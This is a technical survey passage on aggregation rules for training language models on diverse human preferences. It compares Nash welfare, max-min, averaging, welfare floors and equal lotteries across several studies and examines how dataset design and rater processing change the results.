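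The test was probably small, too. The other evaluations used 1,396 of the 1,687 participants, leaving at most 291 for this one. When 224 people evaluated a smaller model, the confidence interval on a win rate was about 5.5 points either way. A test of similar size could easily miss a difference of a few points between rules.

Nash welfare can also rank statements differently depending on whether the rating scale starts at 0 or 1. Suppose five people rate one statement 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. With ratings numbered from 1 to 7, the products are 2,592 and 2,500, so Nash welfare favours the first statement. If the same scale were numbered from 0 to 6, the products would be 625 and 768, and Nash welfare would favour the second.

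### Multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues study Nash welfare in a framework they call multi-party RLHF, which produces one policy for all parties.

The motivating example for Nash welfare has two equally large parties and three responses. One party values the responses at 1, ½ and 0, and the other at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair of responses ties in the pooled comparisons, and all three have the same average utility. Nash welfare and max-min both select the middle response, which gives each party ½.

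Their algorithm first fits a reward for each party, with shared features and separate weights as in SharedRep-RLHF. It then finds which other rewards are also consistent with each party's comparisons. For each candidate policy, it computes the lowest Nash welfare that any combination of plausible rewards gives, and it chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Using the lowest value keeps the algorithm from relying on responses that few comparisons cover. It should also give extra weight to parties whose comparisons provide little information about a policy, because their worst plausible utility is lower.

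Zhong and colleagues prove a bound showing that the chosen policy's Nash welfare approaches the best possible value as data accumulate. The same bound holds for averaging and max-min, so in their theory learning is no harder under one rule than another.

The constant $C$ that they add to every reward to keep utilities positive acts as a zero point. For two groups,

$$(U_A+C)(U_B+C) = U_A U_B + C\,(U_A+U_B) + C^2 ,$$

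so a large constant makes Nash welfare rank policies almost as the average does. In the four-policy example, any constant above 0.55 moves the choice from Y to W, the equal-group average's pick. The constant also removes the protection against rescaling. With $C=1$, Nash welfare picks W, but if B's utilities double before the constant is added, it picks Y.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three prompts, nine responses and 24 parties in three equal clusters. On each prompt, every cluster had its own favourite response, and one response was a compromise. Half the parties made 150 to 3,000 comparisons each, depending on the run, and the other half made twice as many. Over 100 repetitions at each sample size, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party's reward separately or pooling everyone's comparisons. The pooled versions stayed well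 short of the best however much data they had, even when every party had equal weight.

The rewards in this simulation are simple enough that we can work out by hand what each rule would pick with perfect information. The table shows each cluster's average reward before the constant is added.

| Rule | Whose favourite the policy gives | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Cluster 1's on all three prompts | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 |
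| Nash, constant 8.5 (used in the simulation) | Each cluster's once, with cluster 1's on the first prompt | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Nash, constant 20 | Cluster 1's on two prompts, cluster 3's on one | 2.08 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Max-min | Each cluster's once, with cluster 1's on the second or third prompt | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In this simulation, Nash welfare requires a constant above about 4.75. At 8.5 it is close to max-min. Above about 18 it no longer selects the balanced policy, and from about 38 it selects the same policy as the average. The parties' preferences give no reason to choose 8.5 over 20.

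The balanced policy takes turns instead of using the compromise response, and no cluster is worse off on average. This policy counts as fair because Zhong and colleagues apply Nash welfare to averages over prompts. Fan and colleagues argue for applying it to each outcome and then averaging. They imagine a policy that randomly gives one of two users a utility of 1 and the other 0, so each can expect 0.5. The Nash welfare of these averages is 0.5, but it is 0 in every actual outcome. They prefer a policy that reliably gives both users slightly less than 0.5. Their version is harder to optimize, and they prove that even getting arbitrarily close to the best policy is computationally intractable. Taking turns seems more acceptable for an assistant that answers millions of questions than it would in a single decision, though it still leaves somebody dissatisfied with each contested answer.

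Zhong and colleagues did not use human data or train a language model, and none of the PRISM experiments described earlier maximized Nash welfare. The case for training a language model on Nash welfare therefore rests mainly on theory and simulation.

### Rules compared in a simulated warehouse

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, compared several rules in a simulation where agents' utility scales differ widely. A controller watches five warehouses and can inspect one at a time. An uninspected warehouse can become risky and then have an incident. Each agent, or simulated person, cares about certain warehouses and loses utility when they have incidents. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents, so with ten agents, one agent's penalties could be 40 times another's.

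The researchers compared maximizing the sum of utilities and maximizing the lowest utility with rules that use only each agent's ranking of policies. One of these is a Borda count, which here scores a policy by the share of all possible policies that each agent likes less. Another, max-quantile, makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible. To evaluate the results, they rescaled each agent's utility so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, then calculated Nash welfare and the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same utility. They used Nash welfare only for evaluation, and none of the rules maximized it.

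| Rule | Five agents, one warehouse each: Nash welfare | Gini | Ten agents, random warehouses: Nash welfare | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Lowest utility | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Borda count | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The rules based on rankings did much better on both measures. Alamdari and colleagues explain this by the agents' different scales, which affect sums and minimums but not rankings. All utilities in the simulation are costs, so an agent with a large factor tends to have the lowest utility, and max-min probably favoured such agents. In the four-policy example, where utilities are positive, doubling B's numbers instead moved max-min away from B. A larger scale makes a group look better off if its utilities are positive and worse off if they are negative.

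The comparison puts averaging and max-min at a disadvantage because the researchers drew the utility scales at random and then judged every rule on rescaled utilities. Rescaling before applying these two rules would have removed the disadvantage, but the simulation doesn't include those versions. It also sets the zero point at each agent's worst possible policy, a choice that affects Nash welfare.

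The Borda and max-quantile rules need neither a common scale nor a zero point, but they require counting how many policies an agent likes less than a given one. The researchers estimated this from 500,000 random policies, which was feasible with 243 possible states and six actions. They say that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions would need better algorithms. A language model has far more possible prompts and responses than that.

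## Rules compared on the Community Alignment annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared rules on the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who labelled responses for Community Alignment, whereas the warehouse simulation used invented agents. The preferences are the same under every rule, so any difference in who gains and who loses comes from the rule. The comparison covers pooled training, an averaged objective with equal weight per person, an equal lottery over individuals, and welfare floors, which become max-min at their highest possible level. It does not include Nash welfare.

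### Fifteen features and one list of weights per person

Wojtowicz and colleagues kept only annotators with at least 20 responses, which removed at least a fifth of the original pool and left about 57 comparisons per person. A text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converted each response into a list of 4,096 numbers. Because 57 comparisons are too few to estimate thousands of weights, the researchers first reduced each list to 15 features.

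The reduction uses a method that Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) introduced in *From Weights to Words*. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons why someone might choose either one. It condenses the reasons into a short list of themes, then compares the options in many pairs on each theme, for example by judging which response is more concise. For each theme, a regression finds the direction in the encoder's numbers that best matches these judgments. For chatbot responses, the themes included conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and formality. In two experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and on films, features found this way predicted held-out choices 8.1 and 6.8 percentage points better than the same number of random directions. *From Weights to Words* has no such experiment for chatbot responses, where the 15 themes captured 6.2% of the variation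 between responses, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could capture. The Community Alignment study doesn't list its own 15 features.

The Bradley-Terry model fits 15 weights, $\theta_n$, to each annotator $n$'s own choices. The annotator's utility gap between the two responses in pair $z$ is $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$, where $\alpha_z$ is the difference in the responses' features. Each feature difference is multiplied by its weight, and the products are added. For someone with a weight of 2 on formality and −1 on length, a response that is 0.5 units more formal and 0.4 units longer has a utility 2(0.5) − 1(0.4) = 0.6 higher.

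The zero point is again a coin toss between the two responses, so if the model picks the first response in pair $z$ with probability $P_z$, person $n$'s welfare is

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)\,(P_z-\tfrac12)\big] = \theta_n\cdot\psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(P_z-\tfrac12)\big].$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues call $\psi$ the model's impact. Its 15 numbers measure how much more of each feature people receive than if a coin toss decided each pair. Two models with the same impact give every person the same welfare, even if they choose differently on individual pairs. The possible impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Finding the best model, with or without floors, is therefore a linear optimization problem, which the researchers can solve exactly for the pairs that annotators saw.

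This depends on having many comparisons from each person. Brodkey and colleagues show what happens when each user supplies only one. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and a gap of 1 corresponds to log-odds of $\beta$, no method can guarantee a group more than a fraction

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{\beta}+1}$$

of its best achievable welfare in every possible population. The fraction is 92% at $\beta=1$ and 39% at $\beta=5$, because people who choose decisively reveal little about how much they care.

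### The rules on a small example

Suppose half of all response pairs differ only in formality and the other half only in length. Person A prefers formal responses by 3 units, B prefers them by 2, and C prefers casual ones by 2. All three prefer short responses by 1 unit.

The utilitarian optimum, the study's name for the averaged objective, always picks the response with the higher average utility. Pooled training gives the same welfare as the lottery over labelers described earlier. The equal lottery also draws a person at random but always returns that person's favourite response, whereas real labelers are not always consistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the lottery's welfare for every person, exactly or arbitrarily closely, by choosing between responses with the right probabilities, so there is no need to store 2,387 separate models.

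A welfare floor keeps the utilitarian goal but rules out any model that gives anyone less than a stated minimum. The last row of the table is not from the study. It uses the coin toss as Nash welfare's zero point.

| Rule | Formal response chosen | Short response chosen | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pooled training | 65% | 73% | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
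| Equal lottery | 67% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Floor at zero | 75% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Max-min | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nash welfare | 60% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The utilitarian optimum leaves C worse off than a coin toss would, because A's and B's preference for formality outweighs C's dislike of it. If all three always picked their favourite when labelling, pooled training would match the lottery exactly.

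A floor protects C by giving C's preferences more weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model under floors is also the best model for some weighted average, in which only people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight. Here a floor at zero gives C 2.5 times the weight of A or B. Raising the floor from there lowers mean welfare by 0.05 for each 0.1, up to a floor of 0.25. No model can give all three people more than 0.25, so at that floor the rule is the same as max-min.

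With more people, a floor at zero can rule out every model except a coin toss. For example, if we add a person D who doesn't care about formality and prefers long responses by 1, choosing short responses more than half the time harms D. Choosing long ones more than half the time harms A or C, whatever the model does about formality. The coin toss is then the only model that leaves nobody below zero, so max-min picks it too. Among 2,387 people with 15 weights each, almost any change from the coin toss probably harms somebody, so max-min over these individuals may do little better.

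### Who falls below a coin toss

In their main comparison, Wojtowicz and colleagues multiplied everyone's fitted weights by 100, so that each simulated person picks their favourite nearly every time. The utilitarian optimum, pooled training and the equal lottery all left some of the 2,387 people worse off than random choice. Welfare also varied widely between people under all three rules, and more so as the multiplier increased.

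The researchers then solved the problem with three different floors, each closer to zero than the last. Nobody fell below the floor, and mean welfare dropped further each time. They plot this drop without giving it as a percentage. A floor below zero prevents the worst harms but still allows mild ones.

Of the rules without floors, the lottery had the least spread in welfare at high precision, with pooled training a distant second. The gap is a little surprising, because the study proves that the two rules coincide when people always pick their favourite and each person supplies the same share of labels on every pair. Community Alignment annotators judged different prompts, which may explain part of it. A small spread isn't an advantage in itself, since tossing a coin gives everybody the same welfare.

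### The lottery's loss and the size of majorities

On Community Alignment, the equal lottery's mean welfare is 26.0% lower than the utilitarian optimum's. Wojtowicz and colleagues repeated the calculation on three other datasets. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given five facts about each. In the second, 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a food charity, each made 45 choices about which recipient should get a donation. The third, Moral Machine, is a large online collection of choices about whom a runaway vehicle should spare.

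The study measures agreement by the average majority margin. For each pair, the margin is the share of people on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side, and the study averages this over all pairs.

| Dataset | Welfare the lottery loses | Average majority margin | Split with that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 83 to 17 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 80 to 20 |
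| 412 Food Rescue | 31.0% | 0.52 | 76 to 24 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 71 to 30 |

The loss falls steadily as the margin rises. Four datasets would be thin evidence for a general pattern, but most of this one follows from the definitions. Let $m_z$ be the share of people who prefer the first response in pair $z$ minus the share who prefer the second, and let $\bar u_z$ be the average utility gap. On each pair, the lottery achieves $m_z\bar u_z/2$ and the utilitarian optimum $|\bar u_z|/2$, so

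$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_z[m_z\,\bar u_z]}{\mathbb{E}_z[|\bar u_z|]}.$$

The fraction is an average of majority margins that gives more weight to pairs that matter more. A margin counts as negative when the majority opposes the response with the higher average utility. If every pair mattered equally and the majority were always on the utilitarian side, the loss on Community Alignment would be 1 − 0.60 = 40%. The actual loss is 14 points lower, and in the other datasets it is 17 or 18 points lower. This is probably because people agree more on the pairs that matter more, so a lottery loses less utility than the raw margins suggest.

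Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the moderate losses partly to the kind of disagreement in each dataset. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on whether a feature counts for or against an option but differ on how much it counts. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, they often also disagree on whether it counts for or against. But the lottery loses more in the food data than in Community Alignment. Agreeing on what counts in an option's favour doesn't guarantee large majorities, because people who all favour poorer and closer recipients can still choose differently when one recipient is poorer and the other is closer.

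### Who accounts for the cost of floors

To find out where the welfare loss from a floor comes from, Wojtowicz and colleagues removed one person at a time and recomputed everybody else's welfare. They call the difference a participation externality. In the small example, with a floor at zero, removing C raises A's welfare from 0.63 to 1.00 and B's from 0.50 to 0.75. Without the floor, removing C does not change A's or B's welfare.

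On Community Alignment, a small number of people accounted for most of the welfare loss. They would have fallen below the floor, and including them lowered welfare for everybody else. The pattern was the same with a personal floor instead of a common one, which let each person lose at most 5% of the welfare they would get from the best model for them.

The calculation takes the model without C as its starting point, so a few unusual people appear to lower the model's quality for thousands, which a developer could read as an argument against strict floors. Starting from a model made for C, one could equally say that A and B lower its quality for C. The study also defines two rules that limit such losses, but doesn't test them on the data. One limits how far accommodating any one person may reduce the average welfare of everyone else below its level under a reference model. The other, called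 public spirit, lets a person lose welfare if society gains enough in return. With a public-spirit parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a person's loss times $1-\gamma$ may not exceed the gain in mean welfare times $\gamma$. In the small example, measured from a coin toss, C loses 0.25 at the utilitarian optimum while the mean rises by 0.50, so the rule permits that model when $\gamma$ is at least one third.

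Wojtowicz and colleagues also averaged the participation externalities by demographic group, to show how including members of one group affects members of another under the utilitarian optimum and under pooled training. They charted these averages beside the person-by-person effects for a sample of 100 people. They used the charts to demonstrate the method and drew no conclusion about which groups gain or lose.

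A floor can also apply to a group, using the group's combined preferences in place of one person's, but this protects individuals less. If B and C form a group in the example, their average welfare at the utilitarian optimum is 0.25, so a group floor at zero has no effect and C stays at −0.25. Zhang and colleagues recruited annotators from countries that each contain a wide range of values, so a floor for each country could leave many individuals below zero. The study didn't compute group floors, and it leaves open whether developers could use the method to limit one demographic group's effect on another.

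### How reliable the estimates are

The "model" in Wojtowicz and colleagues' calculation is a list of 15 weights used to choose between two existing Llama responses, not a trained language model. A trained language model can also write something new, such as an answer casual in tone and formal in structure, which might satisfy A, B and C at once. The loss from floors could then be smaller than the calculation suggests. It could also be larger if training can't produce the exact choice probabilities that a floor requires.

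The weights fitted to each person predicted 74.5% of that person's held-out comparisons, against 50% for guessing. This is respectable for so few comparisons per person, but the study doesn't report how well one shared set of weights would predict the same choices. Much of the accuracy could come from tastes that nearly all annotators share, such as a preference for clear answers. The rules differ only because annotators' tastes differ, and the 74.5% figure doesn't show how well the weights capture those differences.

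To test the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features, Wojtowicz and colleagues added a squared term for each feature. On Community Alignment, accuracy rose to 77.3%, but the predicted probabilities became less accurate (log loss rose from 0.512 to 0.544, where lower is better). The richer model helped for 1,079 of the 2,387 people. If the richer model were true, a developer who used the simpler one would lose 4.0% of the achievable mean welfare, so the averages are fairly robust. Individual results are less robust, since the correlation between people's welfare under the two models was 0.79, the lowest of the four datasets, compared with 0.94 for kidney allocation.

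The effects of one person on another are the least certain results. The researchers randomly split each person's comparisons into two halves and computed the effects separately from each half. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.39, compared with 0.90 in the kidney data, where each person answered hundreds of questions. Averaging over demographic groups should cancel some of the noise, but the study gives no reliability figure for the group averages.

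This noise matters most for floors and max-min, which depend on the lowest estimates. Suppose all 2,387 people had a true welfare of 0.5 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.2. The lowest estimate would be about 3.5 standard errors below the truth, at −0.2, and a floor at zero would change the model to protect someone who was already well above it. The few people who account for most of the welfare loss on Community Alignment may include some whose preferences were badly estimated. A simple test would be to set the floors with half of each person's comparisons and measure welfare with the other half.

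The fitting method also affects the utilitarian optimum. It penalizes large weights, and the penalty matters less the more comparisons a person supplies. If two people had identical tastes but one made 20 comparisons and the other 200, they would get different weights, and the person who made 200 would have more influence on the average. The lottery avoids this problem because it uses only which response each person prefers. If C's preferences in the example were three times as strong, the utilitarian optimum would switch to casual responses, but the lottery would stay the same.

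### Using welfare to decide whose labels to buy

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language models under two welfare settings, which determined the data but not the training objective. Developers increasingly use a language model to guess what a person with a given profile would prefer, and the guesses are worse for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues studied which guesses to replace with people's real answers when the budget covers only 20% of comparisons.

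They define a person's utility as one minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for that person. Their welfare function belongs to the isoelastic family, with an exponent $\rho$ in place of $p$. The value of buying a real label for person $i$ is roughly

$$\frac{s}{M}\; w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where $s$ is the expected error that the label removes, $M$ is the number of prompts, $w_i$ is the person's weight and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. At $\rho=1$, current utility doesn't matter and the rule maximizes a weighted average. At $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the values in the experiment, a label for someone at 0.7 is worth 2.5 times as much as an equally informative one for someone at 0.9. Without the constant it would be worth 4.5 times as much, so $\varepsilon$ shifts the zero point and softens the priority for badly represented people. Ding and colleagues prove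 that for low enough $\rho$ the rule picks the max-min allocation, provided that allocation is unique.

One setting gave everybody equal weight with $\rho=1$. The other used $\rho=-5$ and doubled the weight of a random 10% of people. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on the resulting mix of real and guessed labels. Models trained only on guesses predicted preferences worse than models trained only on real labels, and under the second setting the mix closed 75% to 86% of that gap. It also led to better predictions than training with the same number of real labels chosen at random, including for people who weren't in the training data.

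The DPO experiments used synthetic characters, whose "real" labels came from a dataset of simulated preferences. The DPO loss gave every comparison the same weight in both settings, so the experiments don't compare pooled, averaged, max-min and Nash training. They do show that better labels for badly represented people carry over into the trained model.

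## How dataset design changes the comparison

A rule can combine only the preferences that the dataset records. If someone would like a religious answer but all four answers they are shown are secular, the dataset doesn't record that preference, so averaging, max-min and Nash welfare all leave it out. Researchers also decide how to record ratings, what to do when raters disagree, whose labels to collect, how to divide people into groups and how to score the trained model. Each of these decisions can change which rule looks best, or whether the rules appear to differ.

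### Candidate answers that are too alike

Most preference datasets draw each candidate answer independently from a model. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this gives people a real choice. Given four such answers to an everyday prompt, GPT-4o classified at least one as leaning towards traditional values in only 15% of cases, averaged across models, and at least one as leaning towards survival values in 30%.

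If each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one traditional answer about 15% of the time ($1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$), and two answers drawn at random differ on this point only 8% of the time. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues tried three temperatures and found no steady relationship with the range of values. The lean towards secular and self-expressive answers was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

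Preferences are harder to measure when people compare similar answers. Suppose a person's utility rises by 2 units as an answer moves from fully traditional (0) to fully secular (1). This person picks the more secular answer 88% of the time when the choices are at 0 and 1, but only 55% of the time when they are at 0.8 and 0.9. Researchers would need about 40 comparisons of the second kind to learn as much about the person's taste as they would from one of the first kind. With too few comparisons, the estimated utilities of religious and secular people are mostly noise, and a study may find no difference between rules because it didn't measure what people disagree about.

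Negatively correlated sampling, which produced most of the candidates in Community Alignment, has one model write all the answers in a single reply, so each answer can depend on the earlier ones. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction to represent diverse values named neither of them. Nearly half of the sets still had no survival answer.

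### What training methods learn from varied answers

To test whether the candidate answers affect training, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of PRISM from its opening prompts. One kept the original answers from 21 models, another used independent answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the third used negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o replaced the human annotators and labelled every comparison as if it always preferred the answer closer to one end of a value dimension, such as the more traditional answer. The researchers repeated this for all four ends of the two dimensions.

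They used each dataset to adapt two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways:

- prompt steering, which puts ten prompts and their preferred answers in front of the user's question;
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answers;
- DPO;
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several new answers to a prompt relative to one another.

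The "group" in GRPO is this set of answers, not a group of people. GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each new answer with one from the dataset.

Success was the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged the adapted model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's. The fine-tuning methods stayed close to the chance level of 50% with either set of independent answers, but reached about 70% to 90% with negatively correlated answers. One model instructed to give negatively correlated answers produced far better training data than 21 models without that instruction. Training also improved for secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favour. This makes sense because four secular answers give a method little contrast to learn from, whichever direction is the target.

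The same judge, GPT-4o, labelled the data and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge's errors are therefore the same in every version, so the differences come from the candidates. That is a fair defence when comparing datasets, but it doesn't show that the trained models would please a religious person, because GPT-4o may apply a crude standard for what counts as a traditional answer. On 120 PRISM comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 86% of the time for traditional against secular values and 78% for survival against self-expression.

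The experiment covers two dimensions of values, but people also differ in the length, tone and detail they prefer, and ordinary samples may vary more in these respects. Studies that use PRISM's original answers can still detect these preferences. They are poorly suited to detecting religious or political preferences, which may partly explain why reweighting PRISM's raters changed the Soft Panel model so little in the study by Sana and colleagues.

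Varying the candidate answers also changes the rules' results. The pooled ranking is a Borda count, so adding traditional answers can reorder the other answers even if the annotators stay the same. Wojtowicz and colleagues' results on Community Alignment, including the 26% welfare loss under an equal lottery, also describe choices between deliberately varied answers. With ordinary answers, the utility gaps would probably be smaller, but the percentage loss could be larger or smaller.

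### Who rated, and how researchers processed the ratings

Ali and colleagues produced variety differently, by having Wizard-Vicuna answer gender-related prompts under five conditions: with no added instruction, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, and with a focus on equality. For 85% of the prompt-response pairs, raters gave the same answer different scores on the five-point scale.

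The researchers then changed one part of the process at a time and fine-tuned seven models for each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The table gives the average change from the untrained model, except in the rows on who the raters were, which compare two trained models directly. A larger fall in toxicity is better.

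| Choice | Version | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Women instead of men | −0.035 | no clear effect |
| Who rated | Liberals instead of conservatives | no clear effect | +0.049 |
| Who rated | White instead of Black participants | no clear effect | +0.046 |
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 | – |
| Rating scale | Three points | −0.225 | – |
| Rating scale | Two points | −0.198 | – |
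| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 | – |
| Disagreement | Average the ratings | −0.229 | – |
| Disagreement | Majority vote | −0.158 | – |
| Disagreement | One rater's rating | −0.146 | – |
| Disagreement | Only unanimous answers | −0.039 | – |
| Training method | DPO on both qualities | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| Training method | GRPO on both qualities | −0.020 | +0.029 |

On toxicity, processing generally mattered more than who gave the ratings. Replacing men's ratings with women's changed the score by 0.035. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote changed it by 0.084, and using DPO instead of GRPO changed it by 0.139. Only the smallest processing changes, such as the choice between a five-point and a three-point scale, had less effect than the raters' gender. On emotional awareness, the gap between DPO and GRPO was 0.055, barely larger than the effects of the raters'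 politics and ethnicity.

The amount of data explains some of the processing effects. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings per quality, while combining them into one rating per answer gives 1,761. If toxicity ratings differed about as often as ratings overall, the unanimous version kept only about 260 answers, so its poor result is unsurprising. But averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, and averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, while majority voting did much worse than averaging.

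One reason is that there is often no majority. Each answer had about three raters, who chose among five categories. If three people chose at random, all three would differ 48% of the time, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties by chance. Majority voting is then close to picking one rater at random, and the two methods scored nearly the same. An average keeps some information from every rater, including how far apart they were. This suggests that voting on each answer before training does damage by discarding information as well as by silencing minorities.

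The effect of the rating scale is less certain. Ali and colleagues created the two-point ratings by converting five-point ratings after collection and dropping the neutral ones, so the two-point version also had less data. They call the gap between five and three points marginal and the gap between five and two points significant, but report p-values of 0.0140 and 0.0141 for them, so one is presumably a misprint.

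All seven models had weakened or missing safety training, which left plenty of toxicity to remove. The effects would probably all be smaller in a model that was less toxic to begin with. GRPO's poor performance doesn't generalize either. It was among the methods that learned well from varied answers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used a judge's comparisons of answers instead of scores derived from ratings.

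### Whom to ask more

Developers with a fixed budget for human labels also have to decide whose labels to buy. Ding and colleagues tested their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), on two datasets. Roleplay has about 70 invented characters in each of its main regional collections, and a language model labelled about 600 comparisons for each character. OpinionQA contains real Americans' survey answers, and the study used 3,130 respondents from four regions, with 30 questions each. The study simulated buying a "human" label by revealing an answer already in the dataset.

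A small Qwen model first guesses that a person will prefer the first response with probability $\hat p$. Three larger models make the same guess, and their average $\hat\mu$ stands in for the unknown truth. The expected squared error of the small model's guess is

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^2.$$

If the small model gives 90% and the larger ones give 30%, $s$ is 0.57. If the larger ones give 95%, $s$ is 0.05, so WAPA would buy the first label long before the second. It multiplies this gain by the welfare weight described earlier, buys the most valuable label, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that buying one label at a time this way exactly maximizes the estimated welfare. The estimate can still be wrong if the larger models share the small one's mistakes.

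The table shows label quality, as a percentage, after collecting 20% of the labels. The priority group is a random tenth of people. In the last row, this group's weight is doubled, and people with poor labels also get extra weight ($\rho = -5$).

| Labels bought | Roleplay Africa: mean | Lowest tenth | Priority group | OpinionQA Midwest: mean | Lowest tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
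| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 42.7 | 23.9 | 43.7 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 54.3 | 35.8 | 54.2 |
| WAPA, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 | 58.4 | 39.8 | 58.2 |
| WAPA, priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 57.9 | 40.6 | 68.3 |

Random buying removes about a fifth of the error because it corrects a fifth of the labels. WAPA removed 47% of the error in the African collection. Among the invented characters, the priority group made up a tenth of the people. Doubling its weight without accounting for poor labels gave the group over a third of the budget and raised its quality by 9 to 10 points. Accounting for poor labels as well shifted some labels back to everyone else, since the group's members were already well represented.

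The welfare settings had different effects on real and invented people. In OpinionQA, switching from equal weights to the priority setting raised the lowest tenth by 0.9 to 3.3 points in all four regions. In Roleplay, the lowest tenth fell slightly in three of the four main collections. The model's prediction error varied far more among the real respondents, so there was more inequality for the welfare function to reduce. Experiments with invented characters may therefore understate how much the choice of rule matters.

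The small model also predicted real people's answers very poorly. It scored between 42% and 44% across the regions, while spreading the probability evenly would score 62.5% on a four-option question. Its predictions were evidently confident and often wrong. Even after labels were bought, mean quality stayed below 60%, the score for an even spread on a five-option question. Making the predictions less confident would probably have improved the scores considerably before anyone bought a label.

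Only the invented characters went on to the training stage. The choice of welfare setting hardly mattered there, since no measure of how well the policy predicted preferences changed by more than 0.13 points across four settings in two collections. WAPA beat both buying labels at random and buying the labels the small model predicted with the least confidence by at least 0.37 points. Choosing informative labels therefore mattered more than deciding whose labels to weight more heavily. This is probably because Ding and colleagues put each character's profile in the prompt. The policy could give different characters different answers, so improving one person's labels rarely left another worse off.

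### Countries, parties and learned clusters

In the ratings Ali and colleagues collected, the apparent disagreement depends on how raters are grouped. The researchers estimated how the odds of a higher rating differ between groups after adjusting for the other traits. A value of 1 means no difference, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Comparison | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Sensitivity | Stereotypical bias | Emotional awareness |
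|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against the US | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| Men against women | 0.82* | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.79* | 1.01 |
| Conservatives against liberals | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.28* | 1.04 | 1.27* |
| Black against White participants | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.58* | 1.00 | 1.44* |

These people appear to broadly agree when grouped by country. When grouped by politics or ethnicity, they disagree about sensitivity and emotional awareness, and when grouped by gender, they disagree about toxicity and stereotypes. The gaps are smaller than the odds ratios make them seem. An odds ratio of 0.82 means that if a woman has a 50% chance of giving a higher toxicity rating, a comparable man has a 45% chance.

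Such gaps may not matter to an aggregation rule, because the regression estimates whether a group rates everything higher or lower. If Black participants found every answer more emotionally aware than White participants did but ranked the answers in the same order, one policy would be best for both groups. Models trained on different groups' ratings did behave differently, but Ali and colleagues did not train any on a single country's ratings.

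How researchers group people can determine whether the rules choose different policies. Suppose two countries have religious majorities of 70% and 60%. On a contested prompt, people get a utility of 1 from an answer that matches their religious or secular views and 0 from the other answer. A policy that gives the religious answer with probability $q$ gives the countries average utilities of $0.3 + 0.4q$ and $0.4 + 0.2q$. Both rise with $q$, so averaging, Nash welfare and max-min across countries all choose the religious answer every time. If researchers group the same people by their values instead, max-min and Nash welfare both choose each answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of values in each of the five countries they surveyed, so grouping by country may often make the rules look interchangeable.

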